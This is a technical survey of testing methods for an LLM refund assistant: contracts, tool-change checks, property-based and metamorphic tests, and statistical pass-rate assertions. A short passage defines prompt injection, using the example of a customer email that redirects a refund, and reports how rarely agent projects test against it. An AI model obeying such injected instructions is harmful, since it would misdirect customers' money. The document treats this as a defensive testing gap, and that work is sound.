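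In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), annotators correcting 100 extracted records changed 272 of the 858 values, even though the records fitted their schemas by construction. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that a rigid schema can leave small models no good place to write out the intermediate steps they may need before answering.

Constrained decoding can make some model errors harder to detect in testing. Without the constraint, a new model that handles the shop's prompt badly might produce some replies that fail to parse, and the developers would notice. With the constraint on, the model can instead produce well-formed replies with wrong contents.

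### Meaning and permission

To catch the swapped digits, the harness has to compare the reply with the order record. The refund must go to an order that exists and belongs to this customer, and it must not exceed the price paid. Whether the assistant may pay without asking anyone is a separate matter, because a refund can be correct and still need approval. Ordinary code can check both:

```python
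def decide(call, customer, shop):
    order = shop.orders.get(call["order_id"])
    if order is None or order.customer != customer:
        return "reject"            # meaning
    total = shop.refunded_so_far(order) + call["amount"]
    if total > order.price_paid:
        return "reject"            # meaning
    if total > 100:
        return "ask a person"      # permitted action
    return "pay"
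```

This code rejects the refund to K25. A 150-euro refund for a 150-euro coffee machine passes the checks on meaning and goes to staff. The code adds up the refunds for each order, so the second of the two 90-euro refunds also goes to staff. It rejects a second 38-euro refund for the same kettle.

The same function can serve as a test and as a safeguard in production. In a test against the live model, the developer counts how often each result occurs. If "reject" rises from 1% to 6% of runs after an update, the new model is making more mistakes, even though the harness blocked every wrong payment.

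When a check fails, the fault may lie in the harness, as with the lookup that turned 38 euros into 3800. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) uses a form of contract from engineering that separates the two sides. It consists of assumptions A about the environment and guarantees G by the component. A component whose possible behaviours are M meets the contract if

M ⊆ G ∪ Ā,

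where Ā contains every behaviour in which the assumptions fail. The faulty lookup breaks the assumption that the order data are correct, so a proposal to refund 3,800 euros doesn't breach the model's side. A test suite has to check the assumptions as well, or a faulty lookup would excuse every reply.

A contract should also accept more than one good reply. The assistant might refund the kettle, ask for a photograph or pass the case to staff. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes contracts that accept a class of outcomes, including justified abstentions and escalations. It keeps limits shared by several contracts in a separately versioned file, so the shop could change its 100-euro limit in one place.

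But the following reply passes every check so far:

```json
{"label": "technical",
 "call": null,
 "message": "Please try switching the kettle off and on again."}
```

Contract tests can miss a reply that fails to make a needed tool call. The reply has the right shape, and without a call there is no order to look up and no payment to approve. If a model update makes such replies more common, the contract tests will still pass. Catching them requires a test case that specifies what the assistant should do.

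### When a tool changes

The assistant's tools can also change. For each tool, the program sends the model a name, a description and a parameter schema, and the model's calls depend on all three. Suppose the payments team changes `issue_refund` to take cents instead of euros. The amount is still a number, so the schema stays the same. If nobody updates the description, the model proposes 38 for a €38 refund and the customer receives 38 cents. If somebody updates it, the model proposes 3800, and the harness rejects the call because it still compares the amount with a price in euros. A test that compares only the old and new schemas would miss both faults.

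Such changes are harder to see when tools come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program connects to an MCP server, requests a list of its tools, and passes their names, descriptions and schemas to the model. The server may belong to another company, which can change the list, and therefore part of the prompt, between two conversations with no commit in the shop's repository.

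A developer can save the list of tools that the tests used and compare it with the current one whenever the program starts. A missing tool or a new required parameter can break existing code or mocks. A reworded tool description breaks no code, but it may change which tool the model chooses, so it is a reason to rerun the live tests. A new tool should stay unavailable until someone decides what the assistant may do with it.

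A tool's behaviour can change while its description stays the same. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) makes this point about Agent2Agent, a protocol through which agents publish descriptions of their abilities. An agent can declare one ability and carry out another without anything in the chain detecting the difference. Red Hat's tool, AgentTrust, sends agents synthetic tasks and compares traces of their actions with their declarations. The shop can similarly test an MCP tool by calling it directly on a test account and checking how much money moved.

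### Gaps in 157 agent projects

New tools can also bypass an existing rule. If a server adds `issue_store_credit`, the assistant may be able to give away 150 euros without the approval check on `issue_refund`. Dai and colleagues looked for such overlaps in their 157 projects, each with at least 100 GitHub stars in May 2026. In 152 of them, they found several routes to similar powers, so a control on one route might not cover another. Of those 152 projects, 142 had some form of approval, but that didn't show that it covered every route.

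They also counted the kinds of tests in each project:

| Kind of test | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or red-team exercises | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt-injection or other adversarial tests | 8 | 5.1% |

In a prompt injection, text from a web page, file or message contains instructions that the model then follows. In the shop example, a customer's email might contain an instruction to refund a different order. Dai and colleagues found 45 projects in which untrusted text could lead to an action. They report that 97.8% of the affected projects had no adversarial tests for this problem.

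Controls were missing less often than tests. Of the projects in which the agent could reach passwords or keys, 36.1% had no visible mechanism for keeping them out of logs and tool outputs. Of the projects that needed control over plugins or MCP servers, 27.1% did not explicitly register them.

Dai and colleagues recommend attaching controls to the thing they protect rather than to an interface. In the shop, one limit would then cover all money leaving an order, whichever tool pays it. They also want each powerful route to have a test that fails if someone removes the control. A developer can check for this by deleting the line that returns "ask a person" and seeing whether any test fails.

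The study counts only what is visible in a repository, so it may miss protections in hosted services, and it doesn't measure whether a visible control works. The researchers refined their categories as they went and did not calculate how often independent reviewers agreed. The low count of adversarial tests is probably the firmest finding, since the other kinds of test were plainly visible in the same repositories.

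### Contracts that hold with a stated probability

The shop's approval rule must hold at every step, but the shop can tolerate an occasional curt sentence if the assistant soon returns to its usual tone. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, Bhardwaj (2026) bases a formal definition of a contract on this difference. A contract contains preconditions, invariants on the agent's state, limits on its actions, and recovery steps. The invariants and limits can be hard, meaning that one violation is a breach, or soft, meaning that the agent may recover from a violation.

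Let C_hard(t) be the share of hard constraints that hold at step t, and C_soft(t) the same for soft ones. An agent *(p, δ, k)-satisfies* a contract over a session of T steps if, given that the preconditions hold at the start, both of these are true:

P[C_hard(t) = 1 for every t from 0 to T] ≥ p

P[for every t with C_soft(t) < 1 − δ, there is a t′ from t to min(t + k, T) with C_soft(t′) ≥ 1 − δ] ≥ p

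Here p is the lowest acceptable probability, δ is the share of soft constraints that may fail at once, and k is the number of steps allowed for recovery. Suppose the shop has four soft rules about style and chooses p = 0.99, δ = 0.25 and k = 2. The assistant must then follow every hard rule throughout at least 99% of conversations. Also in at least 99% of conversations, whenever it breaks two or more style rules at once, it must get back to breaking at most one within two steps.

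Because p applies to the whole session, it is stricter than the same threshold applied to each step. If steps are independent, an agent that complies 99% of the time at each step gets through 100 steps without a violation only 37% of the time. The soft condition can allow frequent violations. With k = 1, an assistant could be rude in every second reply and still satisfy it, provided the last reply was polite.

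Bhardwaj's library, AgentAssert, checks such contracts while an agent runs. It can check only the facts it receives, although its PyPI page, *agentassert abc*, advertises "mathematical guarantees". For example, a rule against leaking personal data needs a separate classifier to fill in a field recording whether the reply contains any. By default, AgentAssert reports soft violations without correcting them.

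The evidence that these contracts improve behaviour is weak. In the main experiment, seven models acted as financial advisers in 420 sessions of six turns. In half the sessions, the prompt included the contract's rules and the model got a second attempt after a soft violation. The other half had neither. Average hard compliance was 97.3% with the contract and 96.1% without it, and the difference was statistically significant for only two of the models. These averages also don't show how often the contract was broken. A single hard violation breaks it, and Mistral Large 3 averaged 4.23 per session with the contract while scoring 88.2% for hard compliance.

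Soft compliance was 82.9% with the contract and 98.2% without it. Bhardwaj attributes this to a "transparency effect", in which the contract reveals violations that would otherwise go unseen. But Bhardwaj also says that the same evaluator checked both groups against the same constraints, and if so, visibility can't explain the difference. In a follow-up, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) concede that the baseline detected almost no soft violations "by construction". Either the groups were measured differently or the agents with contracts behaved worse on the soft rules, so the result doesn't show that contracts improve soft compliance.

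The evaluation has other problems. AgentAssert detected every violation in a benchmark of 200 scenarios, but these were synthetic traces with the relevant facts already filled in. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this tests the checking code and not detection in live behaviour. GPT-4o-mini judged the live sessions and was also one of the seven models under test. The paper describes a further experiment as 600 independent sessions under five versions of the contract, yet for each of four models, three of the versions have exactly the same average number of soft violations. Separate runs of a sampled model would be very unlikely to produce identical averages.

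The definition is still useful without this evidence, because a team using it must state which rules are absolute and how long a lapse may last. Showing that an agent meets the definition takes many sessions. Each half of the main experiment ran 30 sessions per model, and an assistant that breaks a hard rule in 3% of conversations has a 40% chance of completing 30 without breaking one.

The follow-up paper has better evidence on a related question, whether one agent can make up for another's failures. When two copies of the same model worked in sequence on retail and financial tasks, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks where either did. Their failures were less strongly associated when the second agent used a different model. The second agent worked from the first's output, so it may have inherited some of these failures. Even so, a shop that uses the same model to handle and check refunds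 shouldn't count on the check being independent, and the order record is a safer source for the checks that code can make.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also say that a measured guarantee holds only for the tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents used to measure it. A model upgrade invalidates the guarantee, and they warn against tools that silently apply an old certificate to a new model. After an update, the shop can keep the text of its contract, but it has to measure compliance again with new conversations.

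## Property-based and metamorphic tests

The checks in `decide` apply to any refund the model proposes, but a developer still has to choose which proposals to test them on. In a *property-based test*, a program makes that choice. The developer writes a *property*, a condition that should hold for every valid input, and a *generator*, which produces random valid inputs. A library such as QuickCheck for Haskell or Hypothesis for Python then runs the code on these inputs and looks for a *counterexample*, an input for which the property fails.

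Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the claim under test as

∀x ∈ X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x)).

Here f is the program, X is the set of possible inputs, pre(x) is the condition that makes an input valid, and P is the property. X is usually too large to test every input, so the test samples it. The Hypothesis library tries 100 inputs by default.

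### Never refund more than was paid

For the support assistant, the most important property is that an order's refunds never add up to more than its price:

```python
@given(price=st.integers(1, 500),
       amounts=st.lists(st.integers(1, 500), max_size=5))
def test_never_refund_more_than_was_paid(price, amounts):
    shop = FakeShop(orders={"K52": price})
    for amount in amounts:
        model = FixedModel(refund_reply("K52", amount))
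        Assistant(model, shop).answer("I'd like my money back.")
    shop.approve_all()
    assert sum(paid for _, paid in shop.payments) <= price
```

The generator produces the model's replies, not the customer's messages, so the test doesn't need a live model. `refund_reply` builds a well-formed reply that proposes the given amount, and `approve_all` stands in for a staff member who approves everything in the queue.

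This test can find a bug in `decide`. Suppose `refunded_so_far` counts only refunds already paid, and Hypothesis generates an order of 412 euros with proposed refunds of 265, 33, 390 and 207. The harness queues the 265 for staff approval, pays the 33 and rejects the 390. It then queues the 207 as well, because it doesn't count the queued 265. Once staff approve both, the customer has received 505 euros.

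The cause is hard to see in those numbers, so the library *shrinks* the counterexample by trying simpler inputs, with fewer list items or smaller numbers, and keeping the ones that still fail. The smallest failing case is an order of 101 euros with refund proposals of 101 and 1. The first proposal waits for approval, the harness pays the second at once, and the approval then brings the total refunded to 102. The developer can fix this by counting refunds that are waiting for approval, so that the limit holds whichever model writes the proposals.

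Few developers use property-based testing. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (Vikram, Lemieux and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 222 of 180,000 Python packages listed the Hypothesis library as a dependency. It also cites interviews in which professional developers had trouble writing generators and thinking of useful properties. Both tasks are harder when the input is a customer's message and a live model answers it.

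### What changes with a live model

A generator of customer messages works better if it first picks the facts, such as the product, the price and the fault, and then writes a message around them with a template or another model. Random strings would mostly be text that no customer would send. The chosen facts also give the test an order record to compare the reply with.

A live model may satisfy a property only with some probability. If the model mislabels 1% of clear messages, a test that tries 100 of them and stops at the first counterexample will fail 63% of the time. The developer has to count violations and use statistics to decide how many to allow.

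Shrinking also becomes unreliable when failures don't repeat consistently. Suppose a long message gets the wrong label in 30% of runs. The library deletes a sentence and tries again. Even if the shorter message fails just as often, it has a 70% chance of passing, in which case the library discards it. Running each candidate ten times lowers the chance that every run passes to about 3%, but takes ten times as many model calls. The library should also remove whole sentences or facts rather than individual letters, because deleting letters soon leaves a message that has no right label.

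*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) measured how often failures repeat by running each of 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, though 62% failed in at least six. The paper concludes that flakiness is not a major concern. That is fair if the aim is to find out whether a model has a problem, but flakiness is still a concern for shrinking, which relies on the result of each rerun. Huo and colleagues add that to reproduce a failure, a developer must control, replay or at least log the random parts of a run, and that current testing frameworks give limited support for this.

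### Relations between two messages

A property can also link the outputs for two or more inputs. This is a *metamorphic relation*, and it is useful when nobody knows the right output for any of them. Cho and colleagues write it as

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

A metamorphic test checks that when inputs are related in a specified way, their outputs are related as expected. For the support assistant, rewording a message should not change its label. "My kettle arrived cracked. I'd like my money back" and "The kettle you sent has a crack in it, please refund me" should get the same label. If they don't, at least one label is wrong, and the test detects this without a reference answer.

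Other relations are directional. Let r(m) be the probability that the assistant proposes a refund after message m. If the customer is owed a refund, adding proof of purchase should not make one less likely:

r(m + proof) ≥ r(m)

This holds only when the receipt supports the refund. A receipt might show that the customer bought the kettle four years ago or from another shop, and the assistant should then be less willing to pay. The generator therefore has to produce receipts that match the order record.

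Sampling alone can break either relation in a single pair of runs. Suppose the assistant handles the kettle message correctly 90% of the time, however the customer words it and whether or not there is a receipt. Two wordings will still get different labels in about 18% of pairs. In 9% of pairs, the assistant will propose a refund without the receipt and refuse one with it. A developer can measure how often sampling causes disagreement by sending the same message twice, and then check whether rewording causes more.

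The choice of rewording also matters. "My kettle is broken, what can I do?" is close to a refund request, but the label "technical" may be right for it. If so, a test that expects the same label for both will raise a false alarm. A test that changes only a comma will miss most faults. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, describes this trade-off between relations that are too strong and too weak. It also reports that many studies run each test only once or a few times.

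When a program takes actions, a test can compare the actions and ignore the wording. Zheng and colleagues describe a benchmark, ReliabilityBench, that treats two runs of an agent as equivalent if they end in the same state. In the shop, both kettle messages should lead to a payment of 38 euros on order K52, whatever the assistant writes to the customer.

### CheckList and METAL

These ideas were in use before chat models became common. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and tool with three kinds of test. Minimum functionality tests are simple cases with known answers. Invariance tests change the input in a way that should not affect the output, and directional tests change it in a way that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

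Developers can write templates such as "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}", which the tool fills from word lists to produce sentences like "I didn't love the food". Google's sentiment service at the time got 76.4% of such sentences wrong. When the researchers added phrases like "You are lame" to tweets about airlines, the service rated the tweets more positively in 34.6% of cases. These systems are long out of date, but a model can still do well on a benchmark and fail simple tests of the same ability. Two research models, for example, were more than 91% accurate on the sentences with negation in a standard benchmark, yet failed simple negation tests.

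Ribeiro and colleagues also gave 18 people two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those who worked unaided wrote 5.8 tests on average and found 2.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing. Those given CheckList's templates and its list of language abilities to test wrote 13.5 tests and found 6.2 such bugs.

*METAL* (Hyun, Guo and Babar, 2023) applied metamorphic relations to three early chat models: Google's PaLM, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. It combined five relation templates with 13 ways of changing a text, such as swapping letters, replacing words with synonyms or stating the user's age or gender. This gave 273 relations over six tasks. One template sends the same text repeatedly to measure how often the output varies when the input doesn't change.

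Llama 2 violated the metamorphic relations in 99% of summarisation tests. This probably overstates its faults, because any two summaries with a similarity score below 0.6 counted as a violation. Some generated inputs were also useless. For example, synonym replacement turned "bad for the body" into "regretful for the dead body". Hyun and colleagues therefore gave less weight to relations whose changed texts drifted from the original, but they didn't check by hand how many violations were real.

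### How many violations are real

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers, collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks, and built a tool, LLMorph, that runs 36 of them. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2 on four tasks: answering questions about a text, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and identifying how two people or things are related. The models violated the relation being tested in 18% of about 561,000 tests. The rate was 14% for GPT-4 and 21% for Hermes 2, but it varied much more between relations, from 0% to 80%.

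Three of the researchers then examined 967 violations and judged 62% to be real faults. They drew equal numbers from each combination of model, task and relation, so this figure doesn't give the share of real faults among all violations. The tool's paper, *LLMORPH* (2026), reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Earlier studies of language software found rates from 0% to 57%, so the problem isn't specific to large models.

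False alarms most often came from how the test changed the input. For example, a relation that adds spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a model can't be expected to recognise. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. The test used a small language model to score similarity, and it sometimes rated two replies as different when both meant "unknown". The test could also report a violation when a model called Charles II the son of Charles I in one reply and his successor in the other, although both are true.

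These results favour relations with simple changes and exact comparisons. Changing capital letters and inserting words produced few false alarms across several tasks. Judging whether one sentence follows from another has only three possible answers, and none of that task's false alarms came from the comparison. The shop's three labels can also be compared exactly, whereas comparing the text of its replies would need a grader.

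### Deriving tests from the prompt

A developer who can't think of properties may find some in the prompt, since it already contains instructions for the model. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses a model to turn a prompt into tests. The tool extracts a description of valid inputs and a list of rules for the output, then writes the opposite of each rule. It generates valid inputs for both the rules and their opposites. The inputs for the opposites are meant to make the model break the original rules.

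For the support assistant, one rule could be that each reply contains exactly one label, and its inverse would be that a reply contains several. To test for this, a tester might write a message like "Your app charged me twice and now it won't open", which the model could answer with "refund, technical".

Sharma and colleagues ran tests for 22 prompts on four models of different sizes. On every model, PromptPex's tests caused more rule violations than baseline tests, which a model generated from detailed testing instructions but no extracted rules. Tests from inverse rules caused more violations than tests from the rules themselves. On average, 89% of the extracted rules were present in the prompt. Some of the others answered questions that the prompt had left open, such as whether a news story can belong to two categories.

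PromptPex's main limitation is that the second model, which checks whether the output follows the prompt's rules, doesn't see the input and so can't tell whether the answer is correct. If the assistant labels the cracked kettle "technical", the reply passes because it contains exactly one permitted label. The researchers also tried to turn the rules into executable checks for Hypothesis. For open-ended text, these checks tended to be superficial, such as whether a rewritten paragraph keeps the names from the original.

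PromptPex also misses rules that the prompt omits. If a developer deletes a refund rule by mistake and generates new tests, none of them will cover that rule. The developer should keep the old tests and run them on the new prompt.

### Models that write tests for ordinary code

Some tools use a language model to write property-based tests for conventional programs, which may not call a model themselves. Vikram and colleagues gave GPT-4 the documentation of 40 Python functions, and it wrote correct tests for 21% of the documented properties.

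Newer tools let the model run its tests and revise them. Naziri and colleagues used one, Agentic-PBT, to test ten large programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the model servers vLLM and SGLang, and sent 180 bug reports to the maintainers. Other people had independently reported 44 of the bugs. Of the remaining 136, maintainers had confirmed 65 by publication and rejected three, and the rest were awaiting a response. These tools raise false alarms too. In an earlier evaluation of Agentic-PBT on Python packages, its developers reviewed 50 of the more promising alarms and judged 28 to be real bugs.

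A shop could use such a tool to write tests like the one for total refunds and find faults in the harness. The results don't show how the assistant's own model labels messages, before or after an update.

### Running the tests across model versions

In principle, metamorphic tests suit model updates well, because they need no reference answers and can pass even if the new model words its answers differently from the old one. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) recommends running them whenever the model or the prompt changes and watching for drift in the failure rate. Cho and colleagues propose the same use, but they didn't test it. Their study compared different models rather than successive versions of one, and so did METAL and PromptPex. Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial services in November 2019 and again in April 2020, but say only that the results were similar.

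*Alteron* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It runs a fixed set of texts through each version of a text classifier, saves the results and compares versions on matching cases. The updates it considers include retraining, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) and quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely). A pilot with four versions and three updates between them found regressions that accuracy on the unaltered texts did not reveal, concentrated in general robustness tests. This supports the idea for classifiers that a team runs itself, but the study is small and doesn't cover updates to a hosted chat model.

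False alarms caused by bad inputs are easier to control in a comparison between versions than those caused by comparison errors. When Cho and colleagues reran violations, 46% of the false alarms from bad inputs failed in all ten runs, compared with 0% to 11% for the different kinds of comparison error. A developer can remove bad inputs by generating the rewordings once, having a person check them, and using the same set for both versions. Comparison errors depend on how the model phrases its reply, which usually changes with the model, so the violation rate can rise or fall after an update even if the replies are just as good as before.

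### An assistant that passes every test

The assistant can satisfy all three properties without doing its job. Suppose that after an update it labels every message "other" and never proposes a refund. It then never refunds more than the customer paid. Proof of purchase can't make a refund less likely, because the probability is already zero. Rewording a message never changes its label, so the measured rate of label changes has improved.

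One reason, as with the contract tests, is that nobody wrote a property requiring the assistant to pay justified refunds. Conventional tests can have the same gap. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a test that checks only whether a sorting function returns its list in order, which a function that drops half the items can pass. None of the three refund properties covers honesty or flattery either, so the tests would also miss a change in either.

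The other reason is that a model can be consistently wrong. Cho and colleagues used data with known answers, so they could count how often the relation held even though the model's answer to the original input was wrong. This happened in about 27% of all tests. The last column of this table follows from their results:

| Task | Relation violated | Original answer wrong | Share of wrong answers for which the relation held |
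|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 17% | 29% | 79% |
| Questions about a text | 12% | 24% | 88% |
| Sentiment | 25% | 18% | 72% |
| Relation between two things | 32% | 87% | 66% |

The last row overstates the errors because the reference answer was only one of several that could be right. In the first row, which is most like the shop's labels, the tests missed about four in five wrong answers. But in 11% of all tests, the original answer was right and the relation failed, so checking only that answer would have missed the fault.

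To catch the assistant that never pays, the shop also needs cases with known answers, such as the cracked kettle and its 38-euro refund.

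## Statistical assertions over repeated runs

Because a live model's replies vary, a test that runs the cracked-kettle case once can fail even if nothing has changed. Instead of asserting an exact output, the developer can make a *statistical assertion* that the pass rate p is at least some threshold θ, such as 0.85, and check it over repeated runs.

The simplest version runs the case 50 times and requires a pass rate of at least 85%, or at least 43 passes. An assistant with a true pass rate of 90% wrongly fails this test 12% of the time, and one whose rate has dropped to 80% wrongly passes it 19% of the time. To control these errors, the developer has to decide how often each is acceptable and choose the number of runs accordingly.

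### Pass, fail or inconclusive

Suppose the assistant passes 45 of 50 runs. The observed rate is 0.90, but a true rate of 0.85 or 0.93 could easily produce the same count. A *confidence interval* contains the true rates that are compatible with the result. In the Wilson interval, a rate p is compatible if

|p̂ − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n).

Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and the square root is the standard deviation of p̂ when the true rate is p. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

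(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 45 passes in 50 runs, the interval runs from 0.786 to 0.957. The threshold of 0.85 lies inside it, so the test can't tell whether the assistant meets the requirement. The honest verdict is "inconclusive":

```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest

def verdict(passes, runs, threshold):
    ci = binomtest(passes, runs).proportion_ci(0.95, "wilson")
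    if ci.low >= threshold:
        return "pass"
    if ci.high < threshold:
        return "fail"
    return "inconclusive"
```

With 50 runs and a threshold of 0.85, this function returns "pass" for 48 or more passes and "fail" for 37 or fewer. An assistant with a true rate of 0.90 reaches 48 passes only 11% of the time. More runs narrow the interval. With 90 passes in 100 runs, the interval is 0.826 to 0.945, which is still inconclusive. With 180 passes in 200 runs, it is 0.851 to 0.934, which is just enough to pass.

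In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) builds a testing tool for agents around these three verdicts. A pass allows the release, a fail blocks it, and an inconclusive result goes to a person.

Many evaluations use a simpler interval, p̂ ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which is misleading for small tests. If all 50 runs pass, the square root is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 1, which would mean the assistant never fails. The Wilson interval for the same result is 0.929 to 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations of tens of thousands of small evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

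All of these intervals assume that the runs are independent and that the pass rate stays constant during the test. Bhardwaj notes that some providers cache replies to identical requests, so 50 runs may return the same reply 50 times. A provider may also update the model halfway through the test. If the oracle makes mistakes, as a grader may, they also affect the measured pass rate.

### How many runs a test needs

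Suppose the shop wants to detect a fall in the pass rate from 0.90 to 0.80. It accepts a false alarm in 5% of tests when nothing has changed (α = 0.05). It also wants to detect a fall of this size 90% of the time (*power*, 1 − β = 0.90).

If the shop already knows that the old rate was 0.90, it needs

n = ((1.645 √(0.9 × 0.1) + 1.282 √(0.8 × 0.2)) / 0.1)² ≈ 101

runs of the new version. The constants come from the normal distribution: a normal variable stays below 1.645 standard deviations 95% of the time and below 1.282 standard deviations 90% of the time.

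Usually the old rate is itself an estimate from a limited number of runs, and its error adds to that of the new one. Each version then needs

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 214

runs. With only 100 runs per version, the test would catch the fall about 64% of the time. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small regressions are expensive to detect. A fall from 0.90 to 0.85 takes about 745 runs per version, although comparing the two versions case by case can reduce this.

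Whether a team can afford so many runs depends on the agent. Bhardwaj estimates that one complex run on a leading model costs 5 to 15 dollars, so 50 test cases with 100 runs each would cost 25,000 to 75,000 dollars. But the short runs in Bhardwaj's experiments cost about three cents each, and a run of the support assistant would probably cost closer to that.

### Stopping early

Checking the result after every run and stopping as soon as an ordinary test shows a significant fall can save money, but it raises the false-alarm rate well above 5%, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. The *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald designed in the 1940s, allows a check after each run.

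After each run, the test divides the probability of that result if the pass rate is 0.80 by its probability if the rate is 0.90, then adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total.

- A pass adds ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.118.
- A failure adds ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.693.

Testing stops when the total reaches one of two boundaries, which depend on the accepted error rates:

- At ln(β/(1 − α)) = ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25, the new version passes.
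- At ln((1 − β)/α) = ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89, it fails.

A test without failures ends after 20 runs, when the total reaches −2.36. Each failure cancels about six passes. If the first five runs all fail, the total reaches 3.47 and the test ends.

The test takes about 54 runs on average whether the true rate is 0.90 or has dropped to 0.80, roughly half the 101 runs that the fixed-size test needs. It takes longest when the true rate lies between the two. At 0.855, the evidence from passes and failures balances out and the average rises to about 80 runs, with some tests running much longer. Developers therefore set a maximum number of runs and treat a test that reaches it as inconclusive. Like the 101-run test, this one assumes that the shop knows the old rate.

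Another approach is to stop when the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that does this. After each batch of results, the tool calculates a Bayesian interval for the success rate. It stops testing an item or group of items once the interval is narrower than a chosen width or has almost stopped shrinking. In nine trials with about 2,000 planned runs each, the tool would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the runs. The scores differed from those of the full runs by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

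Pilditch's tool is more cautious when the success rate is below 1%, because an evaluator looking for a dangerous ability doesn't want to miss a rare success. The shop worries about rare failures in an assistant that nearly always succeeds, so it would have to count each violation as a "success" to benefit from this safeguard. The nine trials did not test the safeguard, because their lowest success rate was about 5%.

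### When no failure has occurred

Some failures should never happen, such as refunding another customer's order. Suppose the shop runs the assistant n times and sees none. If the true probability of this failure is q, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on q is the value at which this equals 0.05:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is close to −3. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 6% after 50 clean runs, or 1% after 300. If the shop handles 1,000 refunds a day and wants to rule out more than one wrong refund a day with 95% confidence, it needs about 3,000 clean runs. The check in `decide` blocks these payments anyway, so the live test measures how often the model attempts them.

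Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo (2025), in *ProbTest*, built this calculation into a plug-in for the Python testing tool pytest. The developer writes an ordinary assertion and states two numbers: a violation probability p, and an error probability ε, which is the accepted chance of missing a violation that happens that often. The plug-in works out the number of runs, k, from the *coupon collector's problem*, which asks how many balls a person must draw from an urn, putting each one back, to see every kind at least once. Here there are two kinds of outcome, violation and no violation, and k is the smallest number for which

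(1 − p)ᵏ + pᵏ < ε.

For ε = 0.05, this gives 299 runs when p is 1% and 2,995 when p is 0.1%, in line with the 3/n rule.

To evaluate the ProbTest plug-in, Christensen and colleagues planted eight bugs in a skip list, a data structure that uses simulated coin tosses to decide where to store an item. ProbTest scheduled between 11 and 767 runs per test, with more runs when the outcome that could reveal the bug was rarer. They repeated each test 1,000 times, and ProbTest found each bug in at least 95.5% of the repetitions. They also tested small programs that had learned to cross a grid by trial and error. One of these programs exceeded its step limit in about 0.2% of runs, and ProbTest detected this in 99 of 100 tests. They did not try ProbTest on language models.

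ProbTest fails at the first violation, so it is unsuitable for requirements that allow some violations. Suppose the shop allows a curt reply in 1% of conversations and the assistant writes one in 0.5%. The assistant meets the requirement, but a ProbTest run of 299 conversations would fail it 78% of the time. If the violation is instead a refund to the wrong customer, which the shop would want to know about even at a rate of 0.5%, the same run has a 78% chance of finding a real fault.

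### More runs or more cases

The runs so far have all used the same message. The shop also wants to know how the assistant handles customers' messages in general, and repeating a few messages many times is a poor way to find out.

Suppose the shop tests ten messages 40 times each. Nine pass every time and one fails every time. That makes 360 passes in 400 runs, and the Wilson formula with n = 400 gives an interval of 0.867 to 0.926. This interval is far too narrow, because repeating a message added little information after the first few runs. The effective sample size is ten messages, and the interval for 9 passes out of 10 is 0.596 to 0.982.

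Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, write the variance of the average pass rate as

Var = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT),

where n is now the number of cases and T the number of runs per case. The *between-case variance*, σ_b², describes how much the true pass rate differs from one case to another. The *within-case variance*, σ_w², describes how much runs of the same case differ. Increasing T reduces only the second term. If the budget allows a fixed number of runs, nT, the second term is fixed too, and the only way to reduce the variance is to use more cases.

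Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, with a budget of 400 runs, testing 100 cases 4 times each gives a standard error 68% smaller than testing 10 cases 40 times each. They assume that the between-case variance is five times the within-case variance, a higher ratio than any they measured. Using more cases with fewer runs each would still help at the lowest ratio they measured, about 0.44, where the standard error would be 61% smaller.

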